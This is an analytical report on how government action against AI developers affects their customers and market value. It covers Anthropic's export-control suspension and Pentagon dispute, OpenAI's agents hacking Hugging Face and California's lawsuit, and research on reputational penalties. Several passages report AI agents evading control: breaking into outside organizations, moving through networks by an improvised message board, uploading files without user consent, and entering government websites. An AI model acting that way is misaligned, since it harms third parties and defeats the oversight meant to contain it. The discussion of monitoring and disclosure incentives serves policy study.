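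Anthropic's customers had such an interruption in June 2026. On 12 June the federal government applied export controls to the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

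Customers who bought the models through another company also lost access. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to restore access too. Vercel, which gives programmers access to many models through one gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all users without knowing whether it would come back, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Its customers could still send requests to other developers' models through the same gateway.

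The order also created work for businesses that build Claude into their products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A small software company might reasonably choose a different model to avoid this work.

Many businesses still stayed with Anthropic or joined it. Spending data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, shows that 41% of the firms it covers paid Anthropic in May and almost 44% did in July (Сизов, 2026). *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, the Ukrainian report that gives these figures, also quotes Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, who found the adoption of Fable 5 disappointing, given its price and the data storage requirements that regulators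 had imposed. Anthropic had upset some customers by warning that it had to keep Fable users' data for 30 days.

If Kharazian is right, the conditions that came with the model did more commercial harm than its absence. This could matter to OpenAI if it settles with California. Customers might forgive a brief interruption but object to a permanent requirement that OpenAI record more of what they do. But Fable 5 is an expensive model for a fairly narrow set of tasks, so regulators may have had little to do with its slow start.

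### What keeps customers, and what lets them go

When a business uses a model seriously, its engineers have usually written instructions that work well with that model, connected it to company databases and tested it for mistakes. Suppose a company uses Arden's model for 30 tasks, and moving and retesting each one takes two engineers a week. Switching would take 60 weeks of engineering time before anyone benefited from it.

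Prepaid commitments and pricing also discourage business customers from leaving. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI can reduce a customer's discount if the customer lowers its minimum commitment at renewal. A company that moves a third of its work elsewhere might therefore pay a higher price for the rest.

The customer also needs a better supplier to switch to. A bank that leaves OpenAI because of escaped agents can't assume that Anthropic is safer, since EU officials have questioned both companies about incidents of this kind. If the rival is worse at the bank's main task, the bank has even less reason to switch.

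Customers of the leading developers have tended to buy more over time. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (PitchBook, June 2026) estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that for every $100 customers paid a year earlier, the same group now paid $140, including the effect of those who left or spent less. Developers can therefore lose some customers without their total revenue from existing customers falling.

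But many businesses can reduce their use of one developer without replacing it completely. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 40.6% of the firms in Ramp's data paid OpenAI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 56.8% paid for any AI product. The first two shares add up to 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of firms paid both companies, including at least 70% of OpenAI's customers. Those customers already had an account with OpenAI's main rival, and many had probably completed a security review, so they could shift work to it gradually as contracts allowed.

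Buying through a cloud provider can make switching easier still. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Amazon, for example, sells competing models through its Bedrock platform. A customer there can try a different model under its existing agreement with Amazon, without negotiating with a new supplier. It may also be able to use money prepaid to the cloud provider on either model, whereas money promised directly to OpenAI has to be spent there.

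### Have customers left OpenAI?

No large company or public body appears to have publicly said that it paused, restricted or ended its use of OpenAI because of the Hugging Face attack or California's lawsuit. This is weak evidence that customers stayed, because businesses rarely announce such decisions. The 2025 terms also forbid either side from making any public statement about the relationship without the other's written permission, so a customer on those terms that left over the lawsuit could breach its contract by saying so.

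Spending data gives a better picture, at least up to October. Ramp counted OpenAI as a supplier to 39% of firms in May, almost 40% in July, when the attack happened, and 40.6% in October. In October, businesses' spending on OpenAI's models rose 2.1% from the month before, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put OpenAI's revenue for July to September at $10 billion, more than half of it from business customers. None of this suggests that many businesses left after learning of the attack, or after fifteen states wrote to OpenAI about it.

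The data cover only Ramp's customers, which include many technology companies, and leave out businesses that manage their spending through other providers, including many large ones. The sample has also grown, so a change of half a percentage point may mean little. Ramp counts any firm that paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so a company that cut its OpenAI budget from $100,000 to $20 would still count as a customer.

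This is a serious problem because, by Kharazian's estimate, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. In Ramp's index, which covers more than 85,000 businesses, that 1% would be roughly 850. If half of those 850 left OpenAI, its share of firms would fall by no more than half a percentage point, but it could lose about 40% of its revenue from businesses in the index. Spending on OpenAI's models rose in October, so such an exodus probably hadn't happened by then.

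Growth in the market can also hide a loss of customers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts businesses' annual spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a large estimate, but the market clearly grew a great deal. A developer whose sales only doubled in that time would have lost about half its share. By October growth had slowed, and Ramp reported a rise of 1.65% for the month, so a large loss of customers should now be easier to notice.

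The October figures can't show how businesses reacted to California's lawsuit, which came on 16 November. Ramp's November figures weren't out by early December and will cover only two weeks after the suit. Annual contracts will delay the evidence further. For example, a customer that decided to leave on the day Bonta sued may still be paying OpenAI in spring 2027 if its contract doesn't come up for renewal until June.

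SpaceX's AI business is another reason to doubt that official investigations quickly drive business customers away. Authorities in several countries had been investigating Grok's sexual images since January, yet the share of Ramp's firms paying for SpaceX's AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%. Businesses may see an image scandal on a social network as irrelevant to a coding tool. They might worry more about agents that break into other companies, because they give such agents access to their own systems.

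### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest case of government action disrupting an AI developer's customers involves Anthropic. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose.

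In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that may endanger national security. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). An aircraft manufacturer, for example, could no longer use Claude to design a fighter jet, but the restriction as Press Rundown describes it didn't cover passenger planes. A contractor might still stop using Claude altogether because keeping the two kinds of work separate is difficult.

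Roytburg reports that the Pentagon itself announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. It also promised not to depend on one AI supplier again. The department had not finished switching after about three months, even with a direct order and an obvious motive to hurry.

Anthropic told a court that what it called an "unprecedented campaign of retaliation" could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Its Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, so most of a loss that large would have to come from other customers. Some would be other federal agencies and defense contractors, but Anthropic was also worried about losing businesses that the government had not told to do anything. Anthropic was asking the court for quick relief, which gave it a reason to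 give a high estimate.

In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning but gives no figure for sales already lost.

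Anthropic's overall business grew very fast in the meantime. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that the company's annualized revenue, recent sales projected over a full year, rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion when it first applied to go public around the beginning of June. PitchBook counted more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. In May, two months after the designation, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data.

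The designation may have reduced Anthropic's revenue despite this growth. If it lowered annualized revenue by $3 billion, growth would have been $36 billion without it, rather than $33 billion, and no outsider could see the difference. Anthropic was also short of computing power because demand was so high. When a developer can't serve everyone who wants to buy, losing one customer frees capacity for another, so the loss barely affects revenue. A developer with spare capacity and slower growth, which may be OpenAI's situation in 2027, would suffer more from the same departures.

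Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider Claude a security risk in its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

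By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Defense contractors have to make decisions in the meantime. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. Even contractors that don't use Claude might wonder whether the Pentagon will object to one of their suppliers next.

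The Anthropic case is an imperfect guide to the effects of a state lawsuit. The designation was a federal purchasing measure aimed directly at customers, and defense contractors had to obey it to keep their Pentagon work. California's suit places no requirements on OpenAI's customers, so fewer of them should leave immediately.

The comparison could also understate the danger to OpenAI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the company's limits on military use, which gave a bank or a hospital little reason to worry about its own data. Some customers may even have admired Anthropic for refusing. California accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents and misleading the public about its safeguards. A bank deciding whether to give those agents access to its payment systems has much more reason to worry about these accusations.

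## How do the secondary losses compare with the fines?

No state case over frontier models had ended by early December 2026, so nobody yet knew the total cost of one to the developer. But economists have studied hundreds of completed cases in other industries. In some, companies lost several times more in market value than they paid in penalties, while in others they lost little or nothing beyond the penalties. The difference seems to depend largely on whom the company harmed.

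### Measuring lost reputation

Reputational loss is the fall in a company's market value beyond what fines, settlements and corrected accounts explain. If customers will probably buy less from a company, or lenders will probably charge it higher interest, investors expect smaller profits and pay less for its shares. Economists can't observe those expectations directly, so they estimate how much of the fall has other causes and subtract that amount.

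They start with an event study. The usual version allows for the fact that some shares swing more than the market. Economists look at the share's daily returns over a long period before the news, often about a year, and work out how it normally moves. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then:

actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the amount by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift.

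Suppose a regulator fines Arden, the invented AI company, $1 billion. Arden is worth $100 billion, and its shares fall by 8% on a day when the market falls by 2%. Arden's β is 1.5 and its α is zero, so the market's fall accounts for three percentage points of the drop. The other five are worth $5 billion, and subtracting the fine leaves a reputational loss of $4 billion.

That $4 billion also includes any other losses the economists did not subtract. If investors expect the fine to lead to a $2 billion class action settlement, half of the $4 billion is a legal cost. If the regulator also banned a profitable product, some of it is lost profit on that product.

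### Companies that falsified their accounts

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases of false financial reporting that the SEC and the US Justice Department began between 1978 and 2002. The researchers had enough data to break down the losses of 384 companies. These companies lost an average of 38% of their market value over the days when news of their case came out.

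About a quarter of that loss (24.5%) was a correction, because false accounts had inflated the share price. Legal penalties accounted for 8.8%, and the remaining two-thirds was lost reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Those penalties include class action settlements as well as fines, so the ratio to fines alone would be higher. Regulators and courts fined the company or reached a civil settlement with it in only 231 of the 585 cases.

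The timing of the losses is especially relevant to OpenAI. Shares fell an average of 25% on the day of the event that first drew the SEC's attention. In more than half the cases where Karpoff and colleagues could identify that event, it was the company's own admission of an accounting irregularity. The average fall was 14% when a company announced an investigation, 10% when the government first disclosed its case, and 5% when the case ended.

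Much of the damage therefore came before the public knew of any official action, though investors may already have been expecting such action. Shares also fell by an average of 15% in the 64 cases where the government was the first to reveal its involvement and the matter was still unresolved.

This pattern suggests that if OpenAI had been listed in 2026, its shares would have fallen most in July, when it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and less in November, when California sued. But accounting fraud is an extreme comparison. Only about half of the 384 companies survived the process as independent businesses, and some may have falsified their accounts because they were already failing. Investors also use a company's accounts to value it, but not its test environments.

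### Whom the misconduct harmed

American cases are hard to study because news about them emerges over several years. In the past, British financial regulators normally said nothing until a case was over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Investor class actions were also practically unknown in Britain.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used this in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They began with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other company news came out at the same time, which left 40 cases.

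Over the three days around the announcement, these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% more than the market explained. Fines came to 0.15% of market value and compensation to 0.12%, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41%. That is about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. (The paper's conclusion gives nine times for both together, which doesn't match its own figures.)

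The average hides a large difference between two kinds of misconduct:

| Average share of market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm only to outsiders (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detected |

The regulators imposed larger fines, relative to the company's size, when the victims were outsiders rather than customers, but investors hardly reacted. A typical customer case involved selling people unsuitable savings products. In one outsider case, the Royal Bank of Scotland was fined £750,000 in 2002 for breaking money-laundering rules. Savers may move their money when they learn that a bank sold bad investments, but they have less reason to leave a bank that failed to check someone else's money properly.

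Armour and colleagues also checked whether the companies were simply losing the profits from a practice they now had to stop. If so, the loss should have been larger for misconduct that clearly made money, such as selling unsuitable products, than for failures such as poor protection of customers' data. They found no significant difference.

Forty cases is a small sample, and 29 of the companies were financial firms. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had removed, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. City AM's *Credible deterrence* notes that the ratio of nine may not hold now that British fines are much larger. Armour and colleagues also cite a study that found smaller reputational losses in a larger sample of American corporate lawsuits.

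Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value after breaking environmental law, but that the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation.

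For the 148 violations where the researchers knew the penalty, legal costs, including cleanup, averaged 2.26% of the company's value, more than the 0.62% fall in its shares. After excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, the researchers estimated that damage to reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss in share value, but they couldn't rule out that it was zero.

Mirova suggests that social media and sustainable investing may have made reputation more important since 2000. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational loss.

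In an earlier paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), Karpoff, Lott and Rankine explain why polluters might keep their customers. They give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they don't buy electroplating, and the plating is no worse for the customers who do. The paper also mentions the counterargument that customers who learn a company falsified its pollution records may start to doubt the quality of its products.

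### What this predicts for OpenAI

By this reasoning, a case about the attack on Hugging Face should do less damage to OpenAI's reputation than a case about misleading its customers. California's suit is about both. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safe testing misled customers as well as the public. He also argues that governments, businesses and others who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments, an argument much like the fishermen's complaint.

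The distinction is less clear for AI agents than for chemicals. An electroplater's customers don't receive its toxic waste, but OpenAI's business customers run its agents on their own systems. If an agent in a test can break into another company, a customer may reasonably wonder what the one in its accounting department can do, and may see the attack as a product defect. But a bank that breaks money-laundering rules also reveals weak controls, and investors evidently didn't expect that to drive customers away.

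The secondary losses depend heavily on whether customers think the products they buy have the same fault. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models in the test lacked the safeguards it uses in its public products. Customers who accept this can assume the attack has no bearing on the products they use. They would find it harder to dismiss an incident described in Cross's *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (2026), in which an OpenAI agent uploaded files to the internet without the user's consent.

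Customers had also heard some of California's accusations before and could have left over them in August, when OpenAI's report described missed warnings of the kind the state alleges. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, and decided that the test could continue. Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier.

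Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) argued on 7 August that OpenAI's handling of the attack was likely to affect the price at which it eventually lists its shares. No state had sued over the attack by then, so any discount investors already wanted was mostly a cost of the incident rather than of enforcement.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook, now Meta, has been through almost the whole sequence of investigations, penalties and lawsuits. On 17 March 2018, newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million.

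Facebook's shares fell by nearly 7% on the next trading day, and by 27 March they were down 18%, a loss of about $95 billion. The Nasdaq Composite fell by about 6% over the same period, so perhaps two-thirds of the loss was specific to Facebook. By 10 May the shares were above their price before the fall. Measuring the reputational loss in May instead of March might therefore have reduced the estimate from tens of billions of dollars to zero.

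The legal consequences took much longer:

| Who acted | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Penalty in 2019 | $5 billion |
| SEC | Settlement in 2019 | $100 million |
| UK privacy regulator | Fine in 2018 | £500,000 |
| Canada's Competition Bureau | Settlement in 2020 | C$9 million |
| Australia's privacy regulator | Settlement in 2024 | A$50 million |
| District of Columbia's attorney general | Lost before a trial judge in 2023 and appealed | None at that stage |
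| Facebook users | Class action settlement in 2022 | $725 million |
| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | Derivative settlement in 2025 | $190 million |
| Investors who bought shares | Class action back in the trial court after the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 | None at that stage |

The FTC's penalty was more than five times the two private settlements combined. The three foreign regulators together obtained less than 1% of the amount the FTC did.

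The FTC could impose such a large penalty because Facebook had violated a 2012 order, and the case also covered other privacy violations. Investors seem to have expected something at least as bad. In April 2019, when Facebook said it might have to pay up to $5 billion, it also reported strong results, and its shares rose about 6% the next day. They rose again in July on news that the FTC had approved the settlement.

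Advertisers, who provide nearly all of Facebook's revenue, mostly stayed. Mozilla, Sonos and Commerzbank paused their advertising in March 2018, but Facebook's advertising revenue still grew by 38% that year, to about $55 billion. This fits the British findings fairly well, because Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of people who used Facebook for free, and advertisers could still reach those people.

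Facebook may have suffered larger losses through its share price. In July 2018 it warned that its growth would slow, and its shares fell by 19% in a day, wiping out about $119 billion of market value. Investors partly blame the privacy scandal. Facebook gave several reasons for the slowdown, including exchange rates and new privacy options for users. If the scandal caused 5% of the fall, that loss was about $6 billion, more than the FTC's penalty.

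The FTC also ordered Facebook to run a strict privacy program for 20 years. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. It would have spent some of this anyway, but obeying the order may have cost more than the penalty.

Most of the private lawsuits were prompted by the newspaper reports, not by the FTC's case. Investors and users had begun suing by 20 March 2018, three days after those reports. The FTC confirmed on 26 March that it was investigating, though the press had reported an inquiry a little earlier. The derivative suit was more closely tied to the FTC's case, because its shareholders wanted the directors to reimburse Meta for the FTC's penalty, among other costs. It settled for less than 4% of that penalty.

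### The figures for an AI developer

The corresponding figures for AI developers are mostly legal limits or examples. Very few are losses that anyone has observed:

| Cost | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Formal penalty for one SB 53 violation | $1 million | Legal maximum |
| Formal penalty for the Hugging Face attack, counting each agent action under the Unfair Competition Law | $44 million | Legal maximum for one way of counting |
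| Formal penalty for misleading one million users | $2.5 billion | Illustration |
| Class action by Arden's investors | $500 million | Illustration |
| EU fine on SpaceX | $560 million | Legal maximum |
| Loss of 2% of OpenAI's business revenue for a year | $400 million | Illustration |
| Reputational loss of 2.31% for a company worth $500 billion | $11.6 billion | Illustration |
| OpenAI's review of its agents' activity | More than $500,000 a day | Observed |
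| Investor, foreign or customer losses traced to a state's case against a frontier developer | None measured | Observed |

The customer figure assumes that OpenAI earns about $20 billion a year from businesses, an estimate based on its July to September revenue. The table leaves out the billions of dollars that Anthropic told a court it might lose in its dispute with the Pentagon, because that figure was the company's own forecast about a federal measure.

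The $11.6 billion comes from applying the average British loss in customer cases to OpenAI's valuation of October 2025. Multiplying SB 53's $1 million maximum fine by the ratio of nine from the same study gives only $9 million, less than a thousandth of that amount.

The two results differ so much because $1 million is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The average British fine was 0.15% of the fined company's market value, which would be $750 million for OpenAI. Armour and colleagues also found that the size of the payment didn't predict the reputational loss, so multiplying a fine by nine is not a sound way to forecast that loss. The $11.6 billion figure is probably too high, because larger companies in the sample tended to lose a smaller share of their value.

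OpenAI's review of its records is the best-documented cost in the table. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company was searching 50 petabytes of data for signs that its agents had done things they shouldn't. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) attributes the figure to the Guardian. Cross reports that by early October the company had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

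At that rate, the review costs as much every two days as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. In 88 days it would reach $44 million, the most California could get by counting each of the agents' actions against Hugging Face separately. The daily cost is still small for OpenAI, at less than 0.5% of its daily revenue.

This cost comes from the incidents, not from enforcement, because OpenAI had to find out whose systems its agents had entered whether or not a state asked. Bot Mutiny reports that the company discovered on 29 September, the day before California served its subpoena, that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June. State subpoenas may since have added to the work, but OpenAI hasn't said by how much.

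### Can secondary losses make up for small fines?

In the accounting cases, companies' market losses were much larger than their legal penalties, which might reassure someone who thinks SB 53's penalties are too low. Karpoff and colleagues use that evidence to question whether Congress needed to increase the penalties for false accounts, as it did in 2002. They add that nobody knows how many offenders escape detection, which makes it hard to say how large a penalty should be.

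For a company deciding whether to take a risk, the likelihood of getting caught matters as much as the penalty. Suppose Arden can save $50 million by not monitoring some of its tests, with a 25% chance that agents escape and the public finds out. With a $1 million fine and no other losses, the expected cost is $250,000, far less than the savings. Skipping the monitoring stops being worthwhile only if discovery would cost Arden at least $200 million, so losses other than the fine would have to reach $199 million.

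$199 million is only about 0.2% of the value of a $100 billion company. A reputational loss at the average rate in the British customer cases would be more than ten times as large. But if the market reacts to escaped agents as it does to pollution, Arden may lose nothing beyond the fine, and it will skip the monitoring.

Secondary losses are thus least reliable when the victims are outsiders, and a serious AI accident could easily harm many people who never dealt with the developer. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that fines should be much larger when misconduct harms outsiders than when it harms customers or investors.

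Penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law can reach billions of dollars if a judge counts every misled customer, but apparently no more than $44 million for the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million whoever the victims are. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could partly make up for these low limits, because its effect doesn't depend on whether customers care.

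### Do shareholders just pay themselves?

Critics of securities class actions object that the money mostly moves between shareholders. Either the company pays the settlement, or its insurer pays and then raises its premiums, so current shareholders bear the cost. Many of them also belong to the class that receives the money.

An index fund might own 5% of Arden and have bought 5% of the shares covered by a $500 million settlement. If Arden has no insurance, the fund bears $25 million of the cost through its stake. Lawyers take $100 million of the settlement and the fund receives 5% of the rest, or $20 million, so it loses $5 million overall. The executive who made the false statement may have paid nothing.

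This is a good argument against class actions as compensation, at least for large diversified funds, but a weaker one against them as a deterrent. Shareholders also bear the cost of a state's fine, yet fines are still widely considered useful. A board that has to explain a $500 million settlement has a reason to ask who approved the statement, and executives who hold a lot of shares lose money along with other shareholders.

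The objection also doesn't apply to reputational losses in the same way. When a customer leaves, Arden's shareholders lose money and get nothing back. The customer's new supplier gains, which is good for safety if that supplier is more careful, but does little good if it has only been luckier or quieter about its failures.

In the 585 accounting cases, the government named 2,381 individuals, and prosecutors charged 558 people with crimes. California has sued only two OpenAI entities and no individuals. Karpoff and colleagues cite some studies that find little effect on the careers of directors whose companies are accused of fraud, and another that finds outside directors lose seats on other companies' boards.

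### Do the losses match the harm?

Penalties should be larger for worse conduct. In the standard economic view, as Karpoff, Lott and Rankine describe it, the expected total of legal and reputational penalties should equal the harm to society. Secondary losses are poorly suited to meeting this standard. In the pollution cases, according to Mirova, share losses rose with the fine or damages but not with the cleanup bill. In the British cases, reputational losses were not clearly related to the fines, although the regulator was supposed to set higher fines for more serious misconduct.

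AI companies' losses could be just as erratic. For example, a chatbot that insults a celebrity may drive away more customers than an agent that quietly enters a hospital's network.

One reply is that deterrence doesn't need this much precision. Arden can decide that $50 million of monitoring is worth buying without knowing whether an escape would cost it $300 million or $3 billion. Customers may also notice problems that a regulator would miss, such as an agent that behaves badly in ordinary office work without breaking any law.

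However, unpredictable losses can make companies too cautious. A developer that fears a huge loss from any escape might stop testing its models for dangerous abilities but still release them. That would lead to fewer embarrassing incidents in tests but increase the risk to everyone else.

### Does the fear of lawsuits discourage disclosure?

California's suit cites OpenAI's own reports, which gives developers a reason to look less for their failures and publish less about them. Other developers would then have less to learn from. OpenAI had said it was publishing the lessons from the July attack in the hope of helping the rest of the industry contain and monitor their models.

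Finding failures can take a deliberate search. Cross reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs to find three in which its models had broken into outside organizations. A developer that never searches will have no incidents to report, and unless a victim complains, a state will have nothing to quote.

Investors may not reward candor much either. In the accounting cases, shares fell by about 26% when the company itself disclosed an irregularity, close to the average for all first events. Karpoff and colleagues didn't set out to test whether confessing helps, though, and the companies that confessed may have had worse problems.

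Companies have a reason to disclose incidents, because staying silent can also lead to losses. Hashim (2026) argues in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* that OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach was more serious than the hack itself, since the agent doesn't seem to have reached particularly sensitive information. According to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, OpenAI apologized on 29 September and admitted that it should have notified the government sooner. If OpenAI had warned the government promptly, it might have suffered only minor embarrassment.

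California also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. If OpenAI had published all of its losses of control in September, the state would have had more material for its complaint, but it could not have accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation.

Mandatory reporting would improve developers' incentives, because a company can't gain an advantage over its rivals by keeping quiet if all of them have to report the same kinds of incident. SB 53 was supposed to work this way, but its reporting threshold was too high to cover the Hugging Face attack. A lower threshold would help, though a company could still avoid finding out about incidents unless the law also required it to monitor its tests. OpenAI itself asked California for such a requirement in August.

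Legislators could also limit how plaintiffs use the reports. Federal law already bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, so that investigators can concentrate on the cause of a crash. California's rules of evidence give companies narrower protection. If a company fixes a danger after an accident, plaintiffs generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was careless. OpenAI could try to rely on this rule for the stricter isolation it introduced over the summer, but the rule doesn't clearly cover a published account of what went wrong.

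A similar rule for AI incident reports would let a state use logs and witnesses to prove that agents had escaped, but not quote the developer's own analysis. Cases would be harder to prove, and some guilty companies would probably get away with more. The rule would remove only the legal risk of reporting, because shareholders and customers could still read the reports and sell their shares or change suppliers. A developer that worries mainly about losing customers would have nearly as much reason to stay quiet as before.
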